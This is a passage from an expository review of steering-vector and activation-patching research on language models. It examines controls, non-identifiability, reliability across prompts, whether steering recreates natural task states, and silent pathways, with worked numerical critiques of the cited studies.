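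Each control must be the same length as v, because a longer vector could otherwise look like a better one. For this reason, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) rescaled vectors from different versions of a prompt to a common length in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

Comparing v with one random vector is not enough, since v would have the larger effect half the time even if it were random too. The chance that a random v would have a larger effect than all of 19 other random vectors is 1 in 20.

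A random vector is also a weak control, because ordinary activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. Shuffling the texts gives a stricter test. The researcher mixes the positive and negative texts, splits them at random into two groups, and scales the difference between the groups' mean activations to the length of v. The resulting vector points in directions in which texts differ but has no systematic relation to the behaviour.

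The reversed vector helps to separate a push along v from a general disturbance. If L(α) is the log-odds of the behaviour at strength α, then

part that depends on the sign = [L(α) − L(−α)] / 2

part that does not = [L(α) + L(−α)] / 2 − L(0)

Suppose the log-odds are −1 without steering, 2 with v and 0 with −v. Steering then raises them by 3 with v and by 1 with −v. The average increase, 2, doesn't depend on the sign and looks like the effect of a disturbance, which leaves only 1 of the 3 that does depend on the sign. That part is still not specific to v, because the effects of small pushes with random vectors also reverse when α changes sign.

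Moving v to another layer is roughly like moving the electrode. The added vector stays in the residual stream until the output, so if it only raised the scores of certain tokens directly, it should work about equally well at many layers. Researchers more often compute a new vector at each layer than move the same one. When Tan and colleagues did this, layer 13 was consistently best in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, even for most of the behaviours they could hardly steer, so their failures were not due to a badly chosen layer. But because the vector and the layer change together in this kind of sweep, it cannot show which one mattered.

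### Many vectors with the same effect

All of these controls compare v with vectors that should fail. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask how many other vectors would succeed. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if every other value would produce different observations. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same outputs on every prompt at every strength.

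Their proof uses the small-push approximation. Let o be the list of scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens. Then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual scores. Suppose that a non-zero vector n satisfies Jn = 0, so that a small push along n changes none of the scores. All such vectors, together with zero, form the null space of J. For any number β,

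J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

Every vector v + βn therefore has the same effect as v, and there are infinitely many of them.

Suppose h has two dimensions and later layers depend only on its first coordinate. Then adding (1, 0) to h has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors point 79° apart. Adding (1, −5) also has this effect, and it points in nearly the opposite direction to (1, 5), with a cosine of −0.92.

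One can object that nothing important is ambiguous here, because the second coordinate has no effect. Without it, all three vectors become (1, 0). In general, two vectors have the same first-order effect exactly when they are equal after removing their null-space components, so the effective part of a steering vector is identified. It is also the shortest of the equivalent vectors, so it can have a larger effect than the others when all are scaled to the same length. For example, (1, 5) scaled to length 1 is about (0.20, 0.98), which has only a fifth of the effect of (1, 0).

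A component that later layers ignore doesn't affect steering, but it matters when researchers use the same vector to measure something. If v = (1, 5) and later layers ignore the second component, the activations (5, 0) and (0, 1) both give h · v = 5, although later layers would treat (0, 1) like (0, 0). A vector can therefore steer well and still be a poor detector of the signal that later layers use. The cosine between two steering vectors is also an unreliable measure of whether they have the same effect.

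The proof also requires J to have a null space. A model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates in h, so J has more rows than columns and need not have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice the outputs depend on far fewer directions than h has coordinates, but this only means that the remaining directions have almost no effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and their definition requires n to have no effect on any prompt. If later layers use the first coordinate on some prompts and the second on others, every direction in the two-dimensional example affects the output on some prompts.

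Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions the models ignore is weak. They recorded activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen, depending on the layer. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so the method would class at least 95% of Llama's directions and 90% of Qwen's as unused, regardless of which directions the models use. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the estimated null space matches that of J.

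### What the experiments add

They tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each trait vector v at a middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They then drew random vectors, removed the component of each along v, scaled the remainder to length 1 and added it to v. Classifiers scored the trait in the answers the models gave to 100 new prompts with the original vector and with the altered one.

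The paper reports the differences as Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores) and treats values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every combination of model and trait. With 50 random vectors it was between 0.08 and 0.29, and three of the ten combinations exceeded 0.2. The original and altered vectors also gave similar scores at strengths up to 3.

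The differences mostly stayed modest when the prompts changed in topic or genre. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores for those traits. This explanation is doubtful because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should make it smaller.

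It is also unclear how much the added component changed the vector. The component had length 1, while v kept whatever length the averaging gave it. If v were 5 units long, the original and altered vectors would point only 11° apart. The paper also tabulates no effect size for v compared with no steering. If v moved a trait by only d = 0.3, a difference of 0.19 between the effects of the original and altered vectors would not be negligible.

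An appendix describes a stricter test, which used an added vector of the same length as v and compared the scores of all possible next tokens. Adding this vector to v changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as v alone did. The scores would hardly have changed if the added vector had no effect on later layers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that, in the same data, adding the extra vector to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v both removes its effect, of size a, and adds the effect of a random vector, of size b. If the two effects are unrelated, the total change is √(a² + b²) by Pythagoras, so the expected ratio is b/√(a² + b²), which is always less than 1. When a = b, the ratio is 0.71, and four of the five Qwen traits are within 0.02 of that. For formality in Llama, a was 119 and b was 64, which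 predicts 0.48, and the measured ratio was 0.47. The ratio is therefore no evidence that the model is insensitive to the added vector.

The added random vectors changed the output considerably in the appendix's test, but in the main tests they mostly had little effect on the trait. The small effect is unsurprising, because a trait score is a single number and a random vector is nearly at right angles to its gradient g. It is also close to what researchers hope to see from a random control. It suggests that most directions do little to the trait, and it is compatible with there being a single effective direction.

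#### Two effective directions

It would be a stronger result to find two vectors that change the behaviour by the same amount but have different effective parts. Suppose that a trait depends on the larger of two coordinates, both of which start at 0. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise it by 1, and neither coordinate is idle. A researcher can distinguish this case from one direction plus an ignored part by combining the two vectors:

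| Vector added | Effect if only an ignored part differs | Effect if the larger coordinate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Either vector alone | 1 | 1 |
| Their average | 1 | 0.5 |
| Their difference | 0 | 1 |

Finding two effective vectors at right angles does not show that there are two separate effective directions, because both vectors may work through the same one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, 100 vectors can all be at right angles to one another and each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same effective direction g, so a long enough push along any of them works through its component along g.

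Venkatesh and Kurapath come closest to the stronger result when they compare each difference-of-means vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d was below 0.27 in all ten cases. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19.

This does not establish two effective directions. Two equally long vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can still share a component almost half as long as either, and that component could produce the whole effect. A small d would also result if neither vector had much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably steer the models, but the comparison needs each vector's effect size relative to no steering, and then the tests in the table.

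Other evidence suggests that methods of building a vector are not interchangeable. Ye and colleagues found that success rates varied greatly with the texts and positions from which they took activations. They also found that when vectors built from finished answers did work, their useful component partly aligned with the direction obtained just before an answer begins. This is consistent with a single effective direction that different methods capture to different degrees.

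### Variation between prompts

Two vectors with the same average effect may still affect individual prompts differently. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured steering prompt by prompt, on models that are now old. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behaviour such as seeking power. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the first answer over the second at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, effects that do not depend on the sign of the strength cancel out of the slope. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour on those questions.

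The form of the answers was part of the cause. For some behaviours the vectors worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was option A, and for others when it was option B. They also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes". Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour but also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes". It then adds 2.5 where "Yes" matches the behaviour and subtracts 0.5 where "No" does. The average over a balanced set is still +1, although half of the questions move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers when they built their vectors, but the bias remained. This bias explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others.

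*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across sets. Random vectors would move answers the wrong way 50% of the time on average, since a random vector and its reverse are equally likely.

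They found two measures that predict which behaviours are easy to steer, both computed from the activations used to build the vector. One is how far the positive and negative activations overlap along v. Less overlap predicts more reliable steering. The other is how well the pairs' difference vectors agree in direction. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3 because the second coordinates cancel, and it describes neither pair well.

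Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which extends this work, divides the length of a typical difference by the length of the mean difference. In the example this ratio is 5/3, or about 1.7. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. The lengths of the individual differences varied by a similar relative amount in all the sets, so the problem was that their directions were inconsistent.

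Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction represents the behaviour poorly. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as the thesis acknowledges, and comes from one model and one question format. Poorly written question sets, or sets that mix several behaviours, could produce the same scattered differences.

The thesis also has evidence on whether a behaviour can have two effective directions. Braun built seven vectors for each behaviour, varying whether the training prompts contained an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types had similar average effects, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs.

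If two vectors differed only by a component that later layers ignore, they would have the same effect on every question. The effects are differences in the model's scores, measured without sampling text, so random word choice cannot explain why the vectors' effects differ on some questions. At least some of the seven vectors must therefore differ in components that later layers use. This is better evidence for several effective directions than the comparison with principal components, although the vectors are equivalent only on average.

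#### What an average supports

One vector might add 1 to the log-odds of honest answers on each of 100 prompts, while another adds 4 on 40 prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 60. Both have an average effect of +1, so it is true of either vector that steering increases the log-odds of honesty on average, but the claim that the second makes the model more honest on a given prompt is false for 60 of the 100. The average is also poor evidence that the second vector captures a general signal for honesty, since adding such a signal should not usually make honest answers less likely.

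Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the vector, so they can report the share of prompts where the behaviour shifted the wrong way as well as the average effect. They can then compare that share with the share for random vectors.

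## Whether steering recreates a state the model enters by itself

A steering vector can have an effect specific to its direction and still put the model in a state it wouldn't enter by itself. Suppose a prompt contains ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by an eleventh English word. The model answers in Spanish because of something it computed from the examples. If a researcher replaces the examples with a steering vector, the model may also answer in Spanish. The same output could occur because the vector recreated what the examples produce inside the model, or because it made the Spanish word more likely by some other route.

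Shih and colleagues first built a case in which an edit demonstrably changes an internal state, then checked whether a common form of steering behaves the same way.

### An edit that changes a state

A researcher has to know what should follow from a changed state to recognise it, so the experiment uses a task with fixed rules. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. One part of the state takes four values and depends only on which moves have happened. The other part is a single bit, the order bit, which also depends on the order of the moves. Each move keeps or flips the order bit, depending on the rest of the state. The task's two versions, Q8 and D8, are named after the mathematical groups that supply their rules.

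The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these states. In each test, they supplied a correct record up to some state and edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token for that state's order bit:

h ← h + Π(μ_edited − μ_original)

Here μ_original is the average activation for the written state, and μ_edited is the average for the same state with the opposite order bit. Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 directions chosen to separate the two values. The edit does not change the written token, so the text may show a 1 while the activation resembles that of a 0. The edit is itself an activation addition that uses a difference of means and a coefficient of 1.

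If the model computes from the edited value, the next bit should depend on both the edit and the next move:

| Next move | Next bit if the model uses the written 1 | Next bit if it uses the edited 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order bit | 1 | 0 |
| Flips the order bit | 0 | 1 |

The next bit followed the edited value in 80% of tests in Q8 and 91% in D8. It did so in only about 2% of tests when the control edits used 16 random directions or directions outside the chosen 16. These controls match the number of directions but not necessarily the length of the edit. If the random edit was the same difference projected onto 16 random directions out of 3,584, it kept only about 7% of its length. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how special the chosen directions are.

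Two further controls give stronger evidence, because they test whether the edit supplies a state or only an answer. As in the earlier example of a running count, an edit that only favoured the token "0" would fail for some moves, here those that flip the bit. In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model gave the bit implied by the actual move more often than the bit implied by the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

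The conflicting-continuation control tests whether the activation at a state's token already contains the next answer, which it could because the list of moves comes before the written states. The researchers copied an activation from another sequence, in which the state really had the edited value but the next move led to a different bit. If the activation already contained the next answer, the model should have repeated the answer from the other sequence. In Q8 it followed the current move in 80% of tests and the copied sequence in 20%, and in D8 it did so in 90% and 10%.

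The result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the next bit followed the edit in 93% and 94% of tests. It did not hold in models without fine-tuning, or in models fine-tuned to give only the final state. In those models the order bit was perfectly readable at the edited token, because it is written in the token, but the next bit followed the edit no more often than chance.

When the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote the record itself, the edit carried through to the final answer in 72% of the scored runs in Q8 and 85% in D8. The researchers scored only runs that were correct up to the edited token, which were fewer than half of the runs in Q8.

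The experiment on area MSTd, where the effect of stimulating one site depended on what the monkey was judging, has some of the same logic. The language-model version is stricter because the task's rules determine exactly what each consequence should be. But training created this state by making the model write it down at every step, so the language-model experiment provides little evidence about how often a steering vector in an ordinary model acts on such a state.

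### Function vectors

For the steering half of the study, the researchers used a method that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. It starts with prompts that give examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and end with a new word. A shuffled prompt contains the same words but pairs them wrongly, so it no longer demonstrates the task. In a translation prompt, for example, "dog" might appear with the Spanish for "cat".

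The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. For each head, Todd's method averages the output at the last token over many correct prompts. It then runs the model on a shuffled prompt, replaces that head's output with the average, and measures

effect of the head = P(correct answer, with replacement) − P(correct answer, without)

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads. Researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

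Todd and colleagues built the function vector from ten attention heads in GPT-J, an open 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. The vector raised average accuracy across six tasks from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", the vector for opposites raised the rate of correct opposites from 0.3% to 68%.

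Todd and colleagues found that the effect dropped sharply when they added the vector in late layers, so they concluded that the vector works by triggering computation in the layers that follow. They describe the heads as carrying a compact representation of the task, which suggests that adding the vector puts the model in the state that correct examples would have produced. Shih and colleagues set out to test this.

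#### Steering the state-tracking model

They first built function vectors for the order bit in Q8. On new examples, these vectors produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the edit described above. But the two interventions looked different. The steering update was 2.19 times as long as the edit, the median cosine between them was 0.254, and only 6% to 13% of the steering update's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the order bit.

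The steering update is mostly outside these directions, as reported, but the part inside them may still be large enough to matter. Multiplying 2.19 by 0.254 gives 0.56, so a typical update contains more than half of the state edit, along with a great deal else. Half of the distance between the averages for 0 and 1 might be enough to flip a bit. Removing this component from the function vector and steering with the remainder would show whether the remainder has any effect of its own, which the lengths and angles alone can't show.

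### The natural-size test

The next experiment used ordinary word tasks. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. For each of 64 new queries, the researchers had a correct prompt and a shuffled one. They intervened on the shuffled run at the prompt's last token.

They scored each intervention by how much it raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, and expressed this as a share of a reference gain:

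E = average gain from the intervention / average gain from the reference

For the reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds by about 82 and 14. The reference is almost guaranteed to work because the last replacement comes just before the output. It is a good measure of how much correct examples help, but its success doesn't show where the model represents the task.

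If steering recreates the natural state at the chosen layer, copying the natural activation at that layer only should also work. So should adding the function vector after shortening it to the length of the natural change, which is the distance between the activations from the correct prompt and the shuffled prompt.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
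| Natural activation at all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Both predictions failed. The function vector worked only at a length far beyond the natural change:

Qwen: 210.80 / 2.74 ≈ 77

Llama: 20.22 / 0.78 ≈ 26

The shortened vectors rule out a possibility that these ratios alone leave open, that the original vectors were much longer than they needed to be. The shortened vectors' effects are roughly proportional to their length, which would predict 0.007 (0.544/77) and 0.032 (0.824/26). (The 95% interval for Llama runs from −0.002 to 0.035.) Nothing here suggests that adding a vector of natural size switches the model into a task state.

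Only the internal measurement shows a mismatch here between the steered state and one the model enters by itself. Steering looks natural from behaviour alone, because it achieved 54% and 82% of what correct examples achieve.

However, the natural change is small partly because a shuffled prompt has the same words and layout as the correct one, so the two activations differ only because of how the examples are paired. Comparing the correct prompt with one that has no examples might give a larger natural change and therefore smaller ratios.

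#### Other vectors of the same length

The researchers also lengthened other vectors to match the function vector at its working length.

| Vector at the same length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same query | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
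| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The evidence against a natural match is clearer in Llama. The natural change at that layer did not help even when stretched to 26 times its length, so the function vector must contain something effective that the natural change lacks. In Qwen, the stretched natural change worked as well as the function vector, but so did the vector for a different task. Whatever the long vectors amplified was therefore not specific to the past tense, so the Qwen result does not show that steering amplifies a natural signal for that task.

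The scoring may explain part of this. The wrong answer came from the same set as the right one, so for "walk" the choice might have been between "walked" and "jumped". A vector could raise the score by making the model rely more on the query word and less on the misleading examples, even if it contained no information about tense.

#### Subtracting the vector later

Shih and colleagues tested whether the model quickly converts an added function vector into a natural task state that then sustains itself. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed. They tried seven vectors in each model, drawn from four word tasks. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they delayed the subtraction until late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when they subtracted the vector at layers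 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, and at layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32.

The model therefore does not quickly turn the vector into something that works without it. But a state the model enters by itself could also fail this test. In the Q8 task, the edit at layer 12 acted mainly through a single attention link at layer 22, and cutting that link removed 94% of the edit's selective effect. Subtracting the edit at layer 15 would presumably have removed the signal before the link could carry it, even though the model uses the edited value as a state. Late dependence on a vector is therefore compatible with a natural signal that stays in the residual stream until a later layer uses it.

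#### Changing the labels of the answers

A function vector might also act as an abstract signal for "the correct answer". The researchers tested this by letting the model answer with one of two arbitrary labels and varying which label stood for the correct answer. Such a signal should favour whichever label is correct.

Steering did not have this effect. On average, it lowered the log-odds of the first label over the second in Qwen by 1.4 when the first was correct and by 0.8 when the second was, so it favoured the second label in both cases, and more strongly when that label was wrong. In Llama, it barely changed the log-odds when the first label was correct and raised them by about 0.5 when the second was. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%.

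This is evidence against a general signal for correctness. It is weaker evidence against a task state, because there is no obvious reason a signal for "put the verb in the past tense" would help a model choose between two arbitrary labels.

### Where a natural task state might be

The failed patch is the most direct evidence that steering does not recreate a state the model enters by itself, but it is also the easiest to overinterpret. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The model may not naturally represent the task at a layer where adding a function vector works well.

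The construction of the vectors makes this a serious concern. In Qwen, the heads that supplied the function vector are in layers 16 to 18, but the researchers added the vector at layer 7. In Llama, the head is in layer 13, and they added the vector at layer 8. During a correct run, those heads have not produced any output when the model reaches the tested layer, so the natural activation there could lack the task signal. Copying that activation would then achieve nothing, even if the model later enters a well-defined task state.

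The researchers also replaced only the activation at the last token. The activations at earlier positions still came from the shuffled prompt, so later layers could attend to the misleading examples again.

An older experiment shows that a single natural activation can be enough to make a model perform a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the real query, "Corn", with a dummy query such as "Plum" and recorded the activation at the final arrow. They then copied this activation into a prompt that contained only the real query and an arrow. Because the dummy query differed from the real one, the activation could not simply contain the answer.

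Across 18 tasks and several models, copying the activation preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without the copied activation, accuracy was about 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where copying worked best, whereas Shih's layers came from a search for the best steering. The best layer for copying was an intermediate one in every model.

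Such a patch can also work when the prompt contains misleading examples. When the prompt demonstrated one task and the copied activation came from another, LLaMA 7B performed the second task in 77%, 78% and 95% of cases for three pairs of tasks. Both experiments use natural activations at one layer and one token, so they contradict any general claim that a model's own task state is too spread out to copy.

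The result depends on the task. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a one-position patch works for a task that draws on knowledge but leaves accuracy near chance (50%) on a categorisation task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a copied task vector acts like one representative example. If so, one vector would not be enough for a rule that a single example leaves ambiguous. Position also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to arise only at the colon tokens just before an answer.

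Restoring natural values at several places can work when restoring them at one place is not enough. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a model is given two symbols and has to repeat either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, it followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8% of the time. The researchers then copied in the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from prompts with ten examples, which raised these rates to 56% and 73%. The examples those outputs came from determined which answer the same two symbols led to. Copying only the nine heads of the final stage gave 18% for ABA, and copying random heads gave less than 1%.

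Shih's experiment therefore still shows that, in two settings, effective steering did not reproduce the natural activation at the place where the researchers steered. It remains unknown whether the steering leads to a natural state in later layers, or whether it works through [a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive](#).

### Moving along natural paths

Researchers can restrict the intervention to natural activations from the start, instead of adding a fixed vector and then asking whether the result is natural. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one per day, lie in order around a loop. They fitted a smooth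 curve through these averages and replaced the model's activation with points along it.

They compared this with moving in a straight line from one average to another, which is what adding a growing multiple of a difference of means does. On a perfect circle of radius 1 with seven equally spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. No ordinary question about weekdays produces an activation there. A path around the circle passes Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model's answers also passed through those days. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

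To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. They used the distance

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and added up the distances from the steered outputs to the nearest natural ones along each path.

| Answers | Distance, natural path | Distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|
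| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The outputs stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural ones on the curved path than on the straight one. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the natural curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was much weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

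This is good evidence that staying close to natural activations keeps behaviour natural. It also shows that a fixed vector can take a model through unnatural states without being unusually long, because both ends of the straight line are averages of natural activations. But layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, and the concept the researchers moved was the answer itself. An activation typical of the answer "Wednesday" should produce "Wednesday" at that layer even if it acts only as an answer. The experiment has no counterpart to the move-swap control, and Wurgaft and colleagues list manipulating intermediate quantities as future work. They also note that concepts such as refusal may have no simple curve to follow.

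### Imitating what a prompt does

Another approach tries to reproduce the effect of an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, have a model write a response under an instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then run the same response through the model without the instruction. The difference between the activations in the two runs at each token is the change the instruction makes.

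This change is strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained an intervention whose strength depends on the activation:

h ← h + αλ(h)z

Here z is a learned direction, and λ(h) is a learned function that is zero where the instruction would have little effect. Training minimises the difference between the steered activations and those the instruction produces, with the intervention at either one layer or every layer.

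To measure how well a method imitates the instruction, they use

relative error = |change from instruction − change from steering| / |change from instruction|

Without steering, the error is 1. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steer at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, so they moved the activation further from its state under the instruction. Their error fell below 1 in later layers. The trained intervention, applied at every layer, came much closer to that state, and from layer 10 onwards its error was smaller than the error between two differently worded instructions for the same trait.

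That last comparison somewhat favours the intervention. Suppose each wording's change differs from their common average by an independent deviation of length d. Two wordings' changes then differ by about √2 × d, but the average differs from each by d. An intervention trained on several wordings at once can therefore come about 29% closer to a wording's change than another wording's change does, just by learning what the wordings have in common.

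Imitating the prompt also improved behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte scored how strongly Llama-3.1-8B showed three traits, keeping its answers as coherent as they were with prompting. A fixed difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 30 out of 100. The intervention trained to imitate the prompt scored 75 at one layer and 96 at every layer, the same as prompting. Fixed vectors at every layer still scored 91 when trained to imitate the prompt, so varying the strength between tokens was not essential. For some formatting instructions, imitation barely improved with training, which suggests that a single direction per layer cannot capture what those instructions do.

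Both studies support a closer match between steering and natural states, but only for interventions designed to stay near the model's own activations. For an ordinary fixed vector, their results agree with Shih's finding that the activation is unnatural at the site of the intervention. The error falls in later layers, which suggests that the model partly returns towards its usual states, an effect that Shih's one-layer test could not detect. But an error just below 1 is far from a match, and even a small overall difference could include the part of the activation that later layers depend on.

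A stronger test would keep the activations natural and vary the operation that follows. Suppose a model has to work out a day from one part of a prompt and then count from it, and a researcher moves the intermediate day from Monday to Wednesday along the natural curve. If the model uses the new value, "two days later" should give Friday and "two days earlier" Monday.

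## Effects produced by routes that ordinary inputs do not use

Consider a network whose input x is either 1 or −1. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is a weighted sum of them with the weights (0, 2, 1):

output = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

On ordinary inputs, the output depends only on the third unit. The first unit also equals x, but its weight is zero. The second unit has the largest weight but is always zero.

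With x = 1, adding (0, −1, 0) changes the hidden units to (1, −1, 1) and the output to −2 + 1 = −1. The addition is enough to change the output from 1 to −1, although the network never uses the second unit. That unit is a silent pathway, a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive but an intervention can activate.

The push would pass several of the tests described so far. Its effect is specific, since a push of the same length on the first unit does nothing. It is also short, with a length of 1, while the hidden activations for the two inputs are about 2.8 apart. The only sign of a problem is the value of the second unit, which never varies on ordinary inputs, so any change takes it outside its natural range.

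A difference-of-means vector for this network would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so adding it would not change the second unit. In larger models, researchers could activate a silent pathway by accident in at least two ways. They may search for an effective direction and find one that uses a silent pathway, or they may add a vector along an ordinary direction and activate a silent pathway in a later layer.

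### Searching for a direction that works

Activation patching can replace a whole activation or only its component along one direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a chosen direction, like adding a vector, can succeed through a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use. This can happen even though the new value comes from a real run of the model, which makes patching look safer.

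Suppose a researcher runs the small network with x = 1 and copies in the component along the chosen direction from a run with x = −1. If the network stores x along that direction, the output should change to −1.

| Component copied | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

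The last row gives the expected output, but for the wrong reason. Along (1, 1, 0), the two runs differ only because their first units differ. But copying the component changes both units, and the change to the second flips the output. The result combines the first unit's information about x with the second unit's influence on the output, although copying either unit alone has no effect.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed how common such effects are in practice. An example can prove that they are possible, but not how often they occur in real experiments. Their frequency is also hard to measure in ordinary models, because nobody knows in advance which successful interventions work through the model's usual route.

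### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) approach the problem more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an altered activation divergent if ordinary inputs of the intended class never produce it.

Interventions can easily produce activations that diverge from natural ones. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods in real models: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions along which patching gives the expected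 answers. All three moved the activations measurably away from the natural ones.

Such a move is harmless to most claims about the model if nothing later depends on it. Let ψ be everything the model computes after the intervention, and X the set of natural activations. The harmless additions include all those in

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X}

These are the ignored components discussed earlier, extended to cover large pushes. In the small network, they include every push on the first unit. Whether they do harm depends on the claim, because an addition that cancels out before the output can still mislead a researcher studying what an intermediate layer does.

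#### A difference of means that switches on a silent unit

Grant and colleagues' main example of harmful divergence uses a difference-of-means vector. A small network has two natural activations of class A and two of class B. Each of its three hidden units computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means "A". The vector, which is the difference between the class averages, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

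| | Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
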